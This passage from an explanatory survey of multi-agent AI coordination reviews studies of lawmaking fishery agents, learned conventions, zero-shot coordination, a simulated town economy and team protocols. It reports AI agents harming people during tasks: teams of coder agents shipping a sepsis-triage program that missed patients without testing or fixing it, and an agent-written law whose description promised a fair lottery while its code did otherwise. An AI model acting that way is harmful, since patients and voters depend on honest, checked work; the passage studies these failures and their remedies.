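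After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose one law. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move resources between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and returns it for repair if it breaks a basic constraint, for instance by creating resources out of nothing. The agents then vote, and a law that wins a majority runs in every later round until they amend or repeal it.

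Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba (the Qwen series) and Mistral, running each one five times in every condition. Most are small models, and none is among the best of late 2026. All five agents in a run used the same model. Comparison groups played the same game and could talk but not make laws. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had deliberately removed someone.

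| | Largest sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Decline | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, lawmaking raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, from 21 runs in 40 to 30. When Rehm paired runs that had the same model and random seed, 12 pairs succeeded only with laws and three succeeded only without them. This gives *p* = 0.035, but correcting for the experiment's six such comparisons raises *p* to 0.211. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one, and GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws. The improvement is plausible, but it could well shrink in a larger experiment.

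Under fatal scarcity it all but disappeared. A catch of 28 feeds four agents, so without savings somebody has to go, either by starving or by law. The agents did see this. They proposed 118 laws that would have removed particular agents at once, and passed two. Most of these proposals would have removed two or more agents, and just one of that sort passed. It removed four of the five, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That was the only run with laws to get through fatal scarcity without starvation. (The law's description promised a fair lottery, but the code chose by length of membership. The voters saw a summary and a list of the immediate effects instead of the code.)

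A catch limit is fairly easy to agree on because it restrains everyone without removing anyone. A law that removes some of the voters is much harder to pass by majority. Two variations on the experiment support this explanation. When the group started with 100 units in its treasury, the success rate under fatal scarcity rose to 27.5%, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The shortfall at the end is 35 − 28 = 7 units a round, so 100 units could cover it for longer than the game lasted if the agents passed a law to share them out. When the models reasoned at length before acting, the success rate was again 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups had removed members. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the rate to only 15%, perhaps partly because these groups passed so few laws.

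Some of the laws did not work. When the treasury was available, agents running Mistral Small 4 enacted a law that topped up poor members' accounts without subtracting the money from the treasury. It passed the trial run because nobody was poor at the time. Whenever the law later triggered a payment, the software cancelled it because it would have created resources out of nothing.

The votes also depended on details that the agents did not control. Rehm took one law from a run and put two versions of it to a vote. The first removed an agent immediately, so the ballot listed that agent's name among the effects, and 8.3% of votes were in favour. The second would remove an agent only if the stock later fell very low, so the ballot listed no one, and 54.7% were in favour. Most voters on the second version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had not missed it. In a separate test under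 fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 91% of votes after a note that praised sacrifice for the community, and in 2.5% after a note that told them to put their own survival first.

These agents had much more freedom than the simulated members who chose between a queue and a ration. They wrote their own operational rules and could amend or repeal them. But Rehm chose majority voting, the ballot layout and the list of things a law could affect, and no law could change any of these. In Ostrom's terms, the agents had no constitutional choice. Language-model agents that pick tasks or roles within a given protocol have even less control.

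### Can a group change every rule?

An obvious next step would be to let the agents amend the voting rule as well, but this raises an old problem, which is that the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. Suppose a committee of five decides everything by majority, including how it decides. The same three members support two motions. Motion A would require all five votes for any future decision, and motion B would ban fishing on Sundays. If the committee votes on A first, A passes and B then fails with only three votes. If it votes on B first, both pass. The starting rules and the members' preferences therefore do not determine whether Sunday fishing is legal. The committee could vote on the order, but it would have to hold that vote before voting on A.

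The philosopher Peter Suber called this kind of problem the paradox of self-amendment. As Pitt and Mertzani summarise his thesis, any system of rules that allows unrestricted changes to its own rules will end in paradox, such as a contradiction or a question that the rules leave undecided. They illustrate it with a six-line program, which says roughly the following:

1. *p* is true if *q* and *t* are both true.
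2. *p* is true if *r* and *s* are both true.
3. *q* is true.
4. *r* is true, and checking it deletes line 6.
5. *s* is false.
6. *t* is true.

When someone asks the program whether *p* is true, it starts with line 1, finds that *q* and *t* are both true, and answers yes. If the first two lines are swapped, the program checks *r* first, which deletes the statement that *t* is true. It then finds that *s* is false and tries the other rule for *p*, which fails because the statement about *t* is gone, so the program answers no. In ordinary logic, the order of the two lines would make no difference, because they are alternative ways for *p* to be true.

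The apparent contradiction in motion A disappears if each rule applies until another replaces it, just as the program followed its instructions in the order it reached them. A passes with three votes and would have failed under the rule it introduces, but it is valid because the old rule was in force at the time. The committee still needs something to set the order of business. And once three members have passed A, any one member can stop a later majority from repealing it.

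A better reply is to make some rules harder to change than others. The committee might pass ordinary rules by majority, but require four votes at two meetings a month apart to change the voting rule. Motion A then fails because it has only three supporters, and motion B passes regardless of which motion comes first. This is much like Ostrom's arrangement, in which people change one level of rules while the level above stays fixed.

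The four-vote requirement makes the difficulty rarer but doesn't remove it, because somebody may ask how the committee can change the requirement itself. If four votes are enough for that too, the top rule still governs its own amendment. If nothing can change it, the members are bound by what the founders chose. Both simulations follow the second approach, since their designers fixed the top rules. In Alanya a legislature controls the top rule, so the fishermen avoid the paradox but depend on that legislature.

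Pitt and Mertzani leave open whether Suber's thesis applies to self-organising software. In practice, how hard a rule should be to change depends largely on how fast it can do damage. In the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, the wrong sharing method could empty a full pool in about ten steps, so members needed to be able to replace it sooner than that. They never had a similar reason to rush changes to how they counted votes.

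## Learned policies and what they can adapt to

The agents in Rehm's fishery could rewrite their laws, but the weights of their language models stayed fixed. Training had already determined how each agent would respond to whatever it read. How well a learned policy like this works in new circumstances depends on its training and on whether anything about the agent can still change afterwards.

### Two learners at the workbench

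In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act, receive rewards and update their policies at the same time, each shifting towards whatever has paid well. A simple learner keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of what each action *a* is worth and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After receiving a reward *r*, it revises the estimate for the action it took:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α(*r* − *Q*(*a*)).

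The expression in brackets is the difference between the reward and the agent's estimate of it. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. If α is ½, the estimate moves halfway to the latest reward.

Suppose A and B play the first workbench game repeatedly without speaking. They score 1 if they reach for the same tool first and 0 if they don't. A starts with a slight preference for the hammer and B with a slight preference for the drill.

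| Round | A's estimates (hammer, drill) | B's estimates (hammer, drill) | A takes | B takes | Reward to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | hammer | drill | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 | drill | hammer | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 | drill (at random) | drill | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.65 | drill | drill | 1 |

In round 1 each agent learns that its choice failed, so it switches to the tool the other has just abandoned, and their choices again fail to match. Without the random choice in round 3 they would keep swapping forever, because A's estimate for the hammer would always equal B's estimate for the drill. Learners usually make a few random choices to explore, and here one is enough to end the swapping. Both agents now prefer the drill, and every further success strengthens that preference.

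Learning is difficult here because the value each agent is trying to estimate keeps changing. If B followed a fixed rule, the hammer's value to A would be fixed at the probability that B takes it, and A's estimate would settle near that value. But B is learning too, so A's past rewards are evidence about an earlier version of B.

The drill was no better a choice than the hammer. If A had made its random choice one round earlier, it would have taken the hammer, and the pair would have settled on that instead.

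### Conventions that strangers do not share

Researchers often train cooperative agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the drawback with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers and score 1 if they choose the same one. A pair trained together learns to match every time, but another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different lever. If each lever is equally likely to become a pair's convention, agents from different pairs match with probability 10 × (1/10)² = 1/10, the same as two people guessing at random.

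If one of the levers gives a reward of only 0.9, self-play agents learn to avoid it, because a pair that trains together can get 1 from any of the others. Two agents that trained separately and both avoid it choose the same lever one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if they both chose the 0.9 lever.

Hu and colleagues devised a training method, other-play, that leads agents to do this. During training, it randomly relabels the game for the partner in ways that leave the game unchanged. An agent that always chooses the third lever then matches its partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever differs from the rest, so no permitted relabelling swaps it with another, and the agent learns to choose it.

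They also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on hints. The maximum score is 25.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
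| Other-play with the extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent named a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from a separate training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. The extra task, predicting whether a card was playable, helped more than other-play alone, apparently because it encouraged agents to rely on facts about the cards instead of codes.

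Twenty members of a board game club then played with two of the agents, averaging 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people also find it easier to play with an agent that has no private code. The method requires someone to tell the training program which relabellings leave the game unchanged, such as swapping the colours in Hanabi.

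Unfamiliar partners cause trouble even without a code. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a model of human play. They played as if their partner would act as they would. If a person standing near the onions went to fetch a plate instead, the agent might fetch one too, leaving the pot half full.

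This sort of error is much less harmful in competitive games, where an agent gains from its opponent's mistakes. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent plans for a reward of 8 but gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

Agents trained with a simple model that imitated human players did better than the self-play agents, both with the model and, to a lesser extent, with real people. Carroll and colleagues attributed the improvement to the agents adapting to the human's play. But the agents had learned how to adapt during training, and in the game they followed a fixed rule that took the human's position and actions into account.

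### Adapting with frozen weights

The workbench example shows how much continued learning can matter. After round 4, A's estimates are 0.3 for the hammer and 0.8 for the drill. Suppose a stranger who always takes the hammer now replaces B. If A's estimates are frozen, A takes the drill and scores 0 in every round. If A is still learning, its estimate for the drill falls to 0.4 and then to 0.2, so A takes the hammer in the third round and scores 1.

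A language model's weights are normally frozen while it is in use, but the model can still adapt partly through its context, the text it receives with each request. In the notation used for MENACE, the weights belong to the fixed function *f* and the context serves as the memory *m*. If the context records two failures with the drill, the model may choose the hammer next. Researchers call this in-context learning. How well the model adapts depends on how training has taught it to use such a record.

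Having the record is not always enough. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares language models with people in a game where each player submits a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. Players cannot communicate or see each other's numbers. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds.

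If four players' total is 20 too high and each of them subtracts 20, the total drops by 80 and ends up 60 too low. The players have to split the correction without discussing who will make it. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error and groups of language models about 139%, so the models tended to overshoot.

Some people dealt with this by keeping the same number throughout a game, which left fewer players adjusting at once. In games that gave the size of the error, 4% of players in small groups did this, compared with 19% in the largest groups. None of the language-model agents did. Maini and colleagues also found that human groups got faster from game to game, by a little under one round per game when they were told only the direction of the error. Most groups of models hardly improved, although every earlier round was in their context.

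The models did worse than people in some respects, but DeepSeek-V3 did better in small and medium-sized groups that were told only the direction. When it reasoned before answering, it reached the target in fewer rounds than people did in those groups. All the models compared dated from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may well do better. To make a small model change its number less often, Maini and colleagues trained it further, rewarding it for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. It then did so more often.

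### Conventions among language-model agents

Groups of language-model agents can establish a convention while they are running. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its choice matched its partner's and losing 50 if it did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five encounters but did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by about round 15. The fourth, which was the oldest, took longer.

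A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how this happens. After one encounter, an agent running Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time if it had matched the other agent's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. A letter that becomes slightly more common therefore produces more matches, and more agents keep it.

The agents had a bias toward M that appeared only once they had a history. An agent with no history chose Q and M about equally often. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. When the two letters were swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Populations therefore tended to settle on M.

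Once a population had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. The proportion of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. So a group can change its convention when some members persistently behave differently, but how easily it changes depends little on whether the new convention is better.

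These agents have memories and respond to experience, yet a table can replace them. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this game with two words. If an agent remembers up to five encounters, and each encounter has four possible combinations of words, there are

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues extracted the model's probability of choosing either word. They then ran simulations in which agents looked up these probabilities without consulting the model, and the results closely matched those of agents running on the model itself.

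Unlike the table formed by MENACE's boxes, which changes with every game, the agent's table of 1,365 probabilities never changes. Experience only determines which probability applies, so within this game the agent is a fixed probabilistic rule with a short memory.

The group's behaviour can become even more predictable than its members'. For one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same word in about 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and almost all with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

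### Following the majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, studied agents with even less to guide them. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. Software then picks one agent at a time, shows it the current choices of all the others, listed under random names, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, get no reward, and are not told to agree.

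Let *m* be the number of agents supporting the first option minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first option was approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 when *m* is 0. They call β the majority force. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, *m* is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option with probability 0.5 if β is 0, 0.6 if β is 1, and 0.77 if β is 3. The formula, which also describes a simple model of a magnet, fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

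A small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and tends to grow if β is above 1. For small *m*, tanh(β*m*) is about β*m*, so the average of the new choices is about β times the average of the existing ones.

Complete agreement requires a stronger force. When everyone supports the first option, the chance that an agent chooses the second is about e^(−2β). If each of *N* agents chooses once, the expected number of dissenters is about *N*e^(−2β). This is less than one if β is greater than ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold more carefully. Below this threshold, a group could still agree completely by chance, but the expected wait grows exponentially with group size.

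Large groups have a second disadvantage, because for most models β falls as the list gets longer. The group size at which β drops below the threshold is an estimate of the largest group that can reliably agree.

| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | At least 1,000, the largest group tested |

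These 2024 models are long out of date, so the figures are not limits on what agents can do now. De Marzo and colleagues compare the figures with the roughly 150 to 300 people in informal human groups, but the comparison is rather loose because each agent saw a list of everyone's choices and only had to pick a letter. In an interview for Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo described majority-following as "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself".

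Since the agents have no memory, each one is a fixed probabilistic rule that takes the list as input. The group organises itself much as ants do on a trail, and it cannot tell whether its choice is a good one. This can make a bad choice hard to undo. Dolan also reports a follow-up study in which a few stubborn agents pushed a population towards a position that its members would not have favoured individually. The rest stayed where they were after the experimenters removed the stubborn agents.

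### A town where wages barely moved

Agents with more available actions can be just as slow to respond. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town based on Lakeside in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents could work shifts, buy food, pay each other and start conversations, and some owned businesses and could set their prices. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks.

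To study demand, Regmi and colleagues compared runs in which few tourists arrived with runs in which many did.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses trading, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | no clear difference |

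Revenue rose because more businesses traded and each took in about three times as much. Almost none of the increase reached the workers, and owners hardly changed their prices. In a typical run, the agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions.

The owners may not have made a mistake, since an owner whose staff keep turning up at the old wage has little reason to pay more. The comparison is also between separate runs, so the owners in the busy town had never experienced a quiet one. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky partly because of how they built the town, and did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have made a difference.

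The agents' use of the conversation tool is better evidence of a failure to adapt. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in at once. The software returned a readable explanation each time, 3,894 times in one run, but the agents kept sending invitations at about the same rate. The experimenters set the limit, and attempts to leave a conversation usually failed too, but the agents could have spent their time on something that worked.

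Regmi and colleagues detected no effect on the economy when they removed the agents' memory tools, though with only six pairs of runs they could have missed a modest one. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured. The agents' behaviour in the town apparently depended much more on their training than on their experience there. Both models were fairly small, and a stronger one might have made more use of its experience.

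The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes an artificial marketplace where experience has more influence than in the simulated town. Agents bid for the chance to act, and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Groups of these agents improved with experience on tasks such as mathematics and chip design, and their members gradually specialised. The marketplace has a built-in learning rule, since an agent's results affect what it can bid next time. In the simulated town, a failed invitation had no effect on later ones unless the agent decided to stop.

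### Which changes a learned policy can handle

A learned policy can cope with a change if the agent can observe it and has met something similar in training. Much recent work on coordinating with unfamiliar partners therefore tries to widen the range of situations agents meet in training. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training with a variety of partners is often not enough. They also vary the environment by blocking some of its states, so that the agent encounters many kinds of imperfect play. The resulting agents did better with new partners, including people. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, address partners who are sometimes out of sight. Their agent infers its partner's location and typical behaviour from the interaction so far.

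An agent can also learn several policies in advance and choose between them during play. The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) sorts partners into types, learns a response to each type in training, and then works out which type it has met. It adapts during play, but only by choosing among responses it has already learned, so a partner who fits none of the types still gets a response designed for one of them.

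Arbitrary conventions are harder to prepare for, because an agent cannot tell from the task which one a stranger has learned. Agents can get round this by relying on something both partners can see. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to attend to the same conspicuous objects, and coordinated better with unknown partners than agents trained only to avoid private codes. People do something similar when they look for a lost friend at a famous landmark.

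Language models have all learned from a great deal of human writing, which might help them coordinate with unfamiliar partners. They avoid the collapse seen in the early Hanabi agents. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi and found that a mixed pair reliably scored between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with copies of themselves. Avoiding collapse is a low standard, however, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners even in very simple games. The models reasoned poorly about their partners' beliefs and made little use of meaningful labels that could have helped them make the same choice.

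The hardest changes to handle are those that make an unused action better without giving the agent any sign of it. Suppose A and B have settled on the drill, and then the reward for both taking the hammer first rises from 1 to 2. If their policies are frozen, they will keep choosing the drill. If they are still learning, A may try the hammer at random, but unless B tries it in the same round, A will score 0 and learn to treat the hammer as worthless. With two people, only one would need to hear about the new reward and suggest that they both switch. Automated agents can do the same if they have a channel for making suggestions and training has made them likely to use it.

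## Assigned and self-chosen roles in teams of AI agents

An agent's suggestion helps its team only if the other agents see it before they act. That depends on the team's protocol, which sets who chooses each agent's role, the order in which the agents work, and what each agent can see on its turn.

### Five ways to organise a team

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) contrasts fixed pipelines with protocols for teams that divide up each task afresh. In ChatDev, a typical pipeline for writing software, agents have set jobs and pass the work along in stages. The table also describes the four other protocols that Dochkina compared in detail.

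| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | Order of work | What an agent sees before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The designers, in advance | Fixed stages | What earlier stages pass on |
| Central coordinator | One agent, for each task | The coordinator first, then everyone else at once | The role that the coordinator gave it |
| Fixed order, self-chosen roles | Each agent, which may also sit out | One at a time, in an order the designers set | The finished work of every agent before it |
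| Announced intentions | Each agent | All at once, in two rounds | The roles that the others intend to take |
| Simultaneous free choice | Each agent | All at once | The roles that agents took in past tasks |

Suppose three copies of a model have to plan a company's move to a new security system, which involves technical, legal and financial work. If they choose their parts at the same time, all three may take the technical part. Announcing their intentions first may not help, since all three may then switch to the legal part. If they work in a fixed order, the second copy finds the technical plan already written and can turn to the legal part.

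The order makes identical agents different, as the numbered forks do for the dining philosophers. Labels can have the same effect. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on two of the four models divided a resource better when each agent had a different number, but not when all nine had the same number.

When agents work in sequence, an early mistake can pass through every later stage. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

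### Dochkina's experiment

Dochkina ran more than 25,000 tasks on eight models, in teams of 4 to 256 agents. The tasks were synthetic and had four levels of difficulty. The easiest involved a single field, such as reviewing the security of one programming interface. The hardest had no single correct answer, such as a dispute over resources between a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief. A separate model scored each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The final score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

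The pilot averaged results from the two hardest levels. The later comparison used only the second-hardest.

| Protocol | Pilot: GPT-4.1-mini, 8 agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 agents | DeepSeek v3.2, 16 agents | GLM-5, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, self-chosen roles | 0.724 | 0.875 | 0.829 | 0.800 |
| Central coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 | 0.738 | 0.713 |
| Announced intentions | 0.510 | – | – | – |
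| Simultaneous free choice | 0.503 | – | – | – |

Agents that worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles came first with every model. With Claude they averaged 14 points out of 16, compared with about 12.3 for the coordinator's team. Dochkina concludes that teams do best with a little imposed structure and a lot of freedom within it.

Agents in the winning protocol, unlike those in the coordinator's, choose their own roles and also see each other's finished work, so its advantage may not come from role choice alone. Sorting the pilot scores by these two features makes the problem clearer.

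| | Agents work at the same time | Agents work in turn and see finished work |
|---|---|---|
| **Roles assigned by a coordinator** | 0.640 | Not tested |
| **Roles self-chosen** | 0.503 to 0.510 | 0.724 |

Among the teams whose agents worked at the same time, the one with assigned roles did better. Among the teams that chose their own roles, seeing finished work raised the score by more than 0.2. Dochkina did not test a team in which a coordinator assigns roles and the agents then work in turn. If such a team scored 0.724 or more, self-chosen roles would account for none of the improvement. Dochkina also explains the results by the information agents have, arguing that finished work is a better guide than an intention, which may change, or a past role, which may not suit the present task.

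The scores have other weaknesses, most of which Dochkina acknowledges. They all came from language models, which may rate long answers more highly. That could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to the previous agents' work. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. Working in turn is also slow, because the last of 16 agents has to wait for the other 15.

A separate test compared free and fixed roles in teams of eight. Free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 (+3.5%) and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519 (−9.6%). Dochkina infers that self-organisation helps only models above a capability threshold. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and Claude's gain is about a third of a point out of 16. GLM-5 also scored higher when its agents chose their own roles in a fixed order (0.800) than when they had a coordinator (0.713). So a model's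 ability to use freedom may depend a good deal on what information it can see.

Dochkina suggests that strong models sit out at the right times, since Claude's agents sat out 8.6% of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8%. But in the same paper Dochkina criticises weaker models for sitting out too often, which does not fit GLM-5's low rate.

Scores did not change significantly as teams grew from 64 to 256 agents, staying between 0.958 and 0.967 (*p* = 0.61). This stability is less impressive given that these were the easiest tasks, with hardly any room to improve, and that about 45% of the agents in the largest teams did nothing. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that web-development teams processed the least text per agent with about eight agents, while the total kept rising as teams grew.

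### When a team does better than one agent

Dochkina compared teams only with other teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also included single agents, with the same total limit on reasoning text as the teams. It covered nine models and six benchmarks. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. The table shows relative changes on five of the benchmarks, so +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

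| Task | Success of a single agent | Change with a lead agent | Change with agents that debate as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting items in Minecraft is harder to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent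 could already see the inventory. The agents' messages also used up part of a fixed token budget, which left less for reasoning. That budget averaged 4,800 tokens (pieces of words) per trial, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026, so teams with larger budgets may lose less.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but this threshold is a rough guide at best. Debate between agents still helped a little with office tasks, where a single agent was already well above the threshold. On command-line tasks, a lead agent cut success by 19.2%, even though a single agent managed only 34.4%. The term in their statistical model that produces the threshold is also no longer statistically significant once they allow for having only six benchmarks.

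Checking answers seems to matter more than the number of agents. When agents worked in isolation and software combined their answers, overall success was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for a single agent. Teams that had a lead or held a debate roughly matched the single agent but took more than 3.5 times as many turns.

Even perfect coordination cannot speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If a share *p* of a job can be done in parallel, *s* workers can finish it at most

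1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast as one. This is Amdahl's law, from the study of parallel computers. Five agents could therefore finish a job about 3.6 times as fast if *p* is 0.9, but only 1.7 times as fast if it is 0.5. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave coding jobs to teams of up to five and found that their speed generally stayed within this limit. Experimenters had assigned the tasks beforehand. When agents picked their own, the teams also had to deal with conflicting changes, extra messages and slow members.

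*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven systems built on older models into 14 types. About 44% of failures came from the design of the system, including agents that disobeyed the task's specification or repeated steps. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's input instead of asking about it. The remaining 24% were failures to check the result. Giving one role the final say raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4%.

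Giving one member the final say is especially useful when that member knows more than the rest. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when the experimenters told them who that member was. The agents looked for a compromise between the expert's view and everybody else's, and larger teams did worse. Seeking compromise also made it harder for a hostile member to mislead them.

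### When nobody checks the whole

A team can also finish every task and still produce something that no member working alone would have accepted. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager split a program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other.

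In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. The test set had 28 cases among 100 patients, so the program had to catch at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be

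(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the agents gave up.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. An operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on the other task.

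Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across all the models, but the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is a correlation, and a Claude model labelled the behaviours. On the news task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

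The tests of possible remedies are better evidence. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or telling coders to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone and name one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of single agents. On the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

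When all eight coders share a duty, each apparently finds it easy to leave it to the other seven. Reporting to the manager had a different weakness, because the manager could read files but not edit them. As a remedy, the experimenters required the team to have a safety lead but let the manager choose one. The safety lead had both the duty and the means to carry it out.

The experiment used only Claude models and treated a single agent's choice between safety and cost as the right one. But the remedy also worked on a different kind of task. When teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, an independent ethics lead raised their ethical scores above a single agent's.

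### Agents that work for different people

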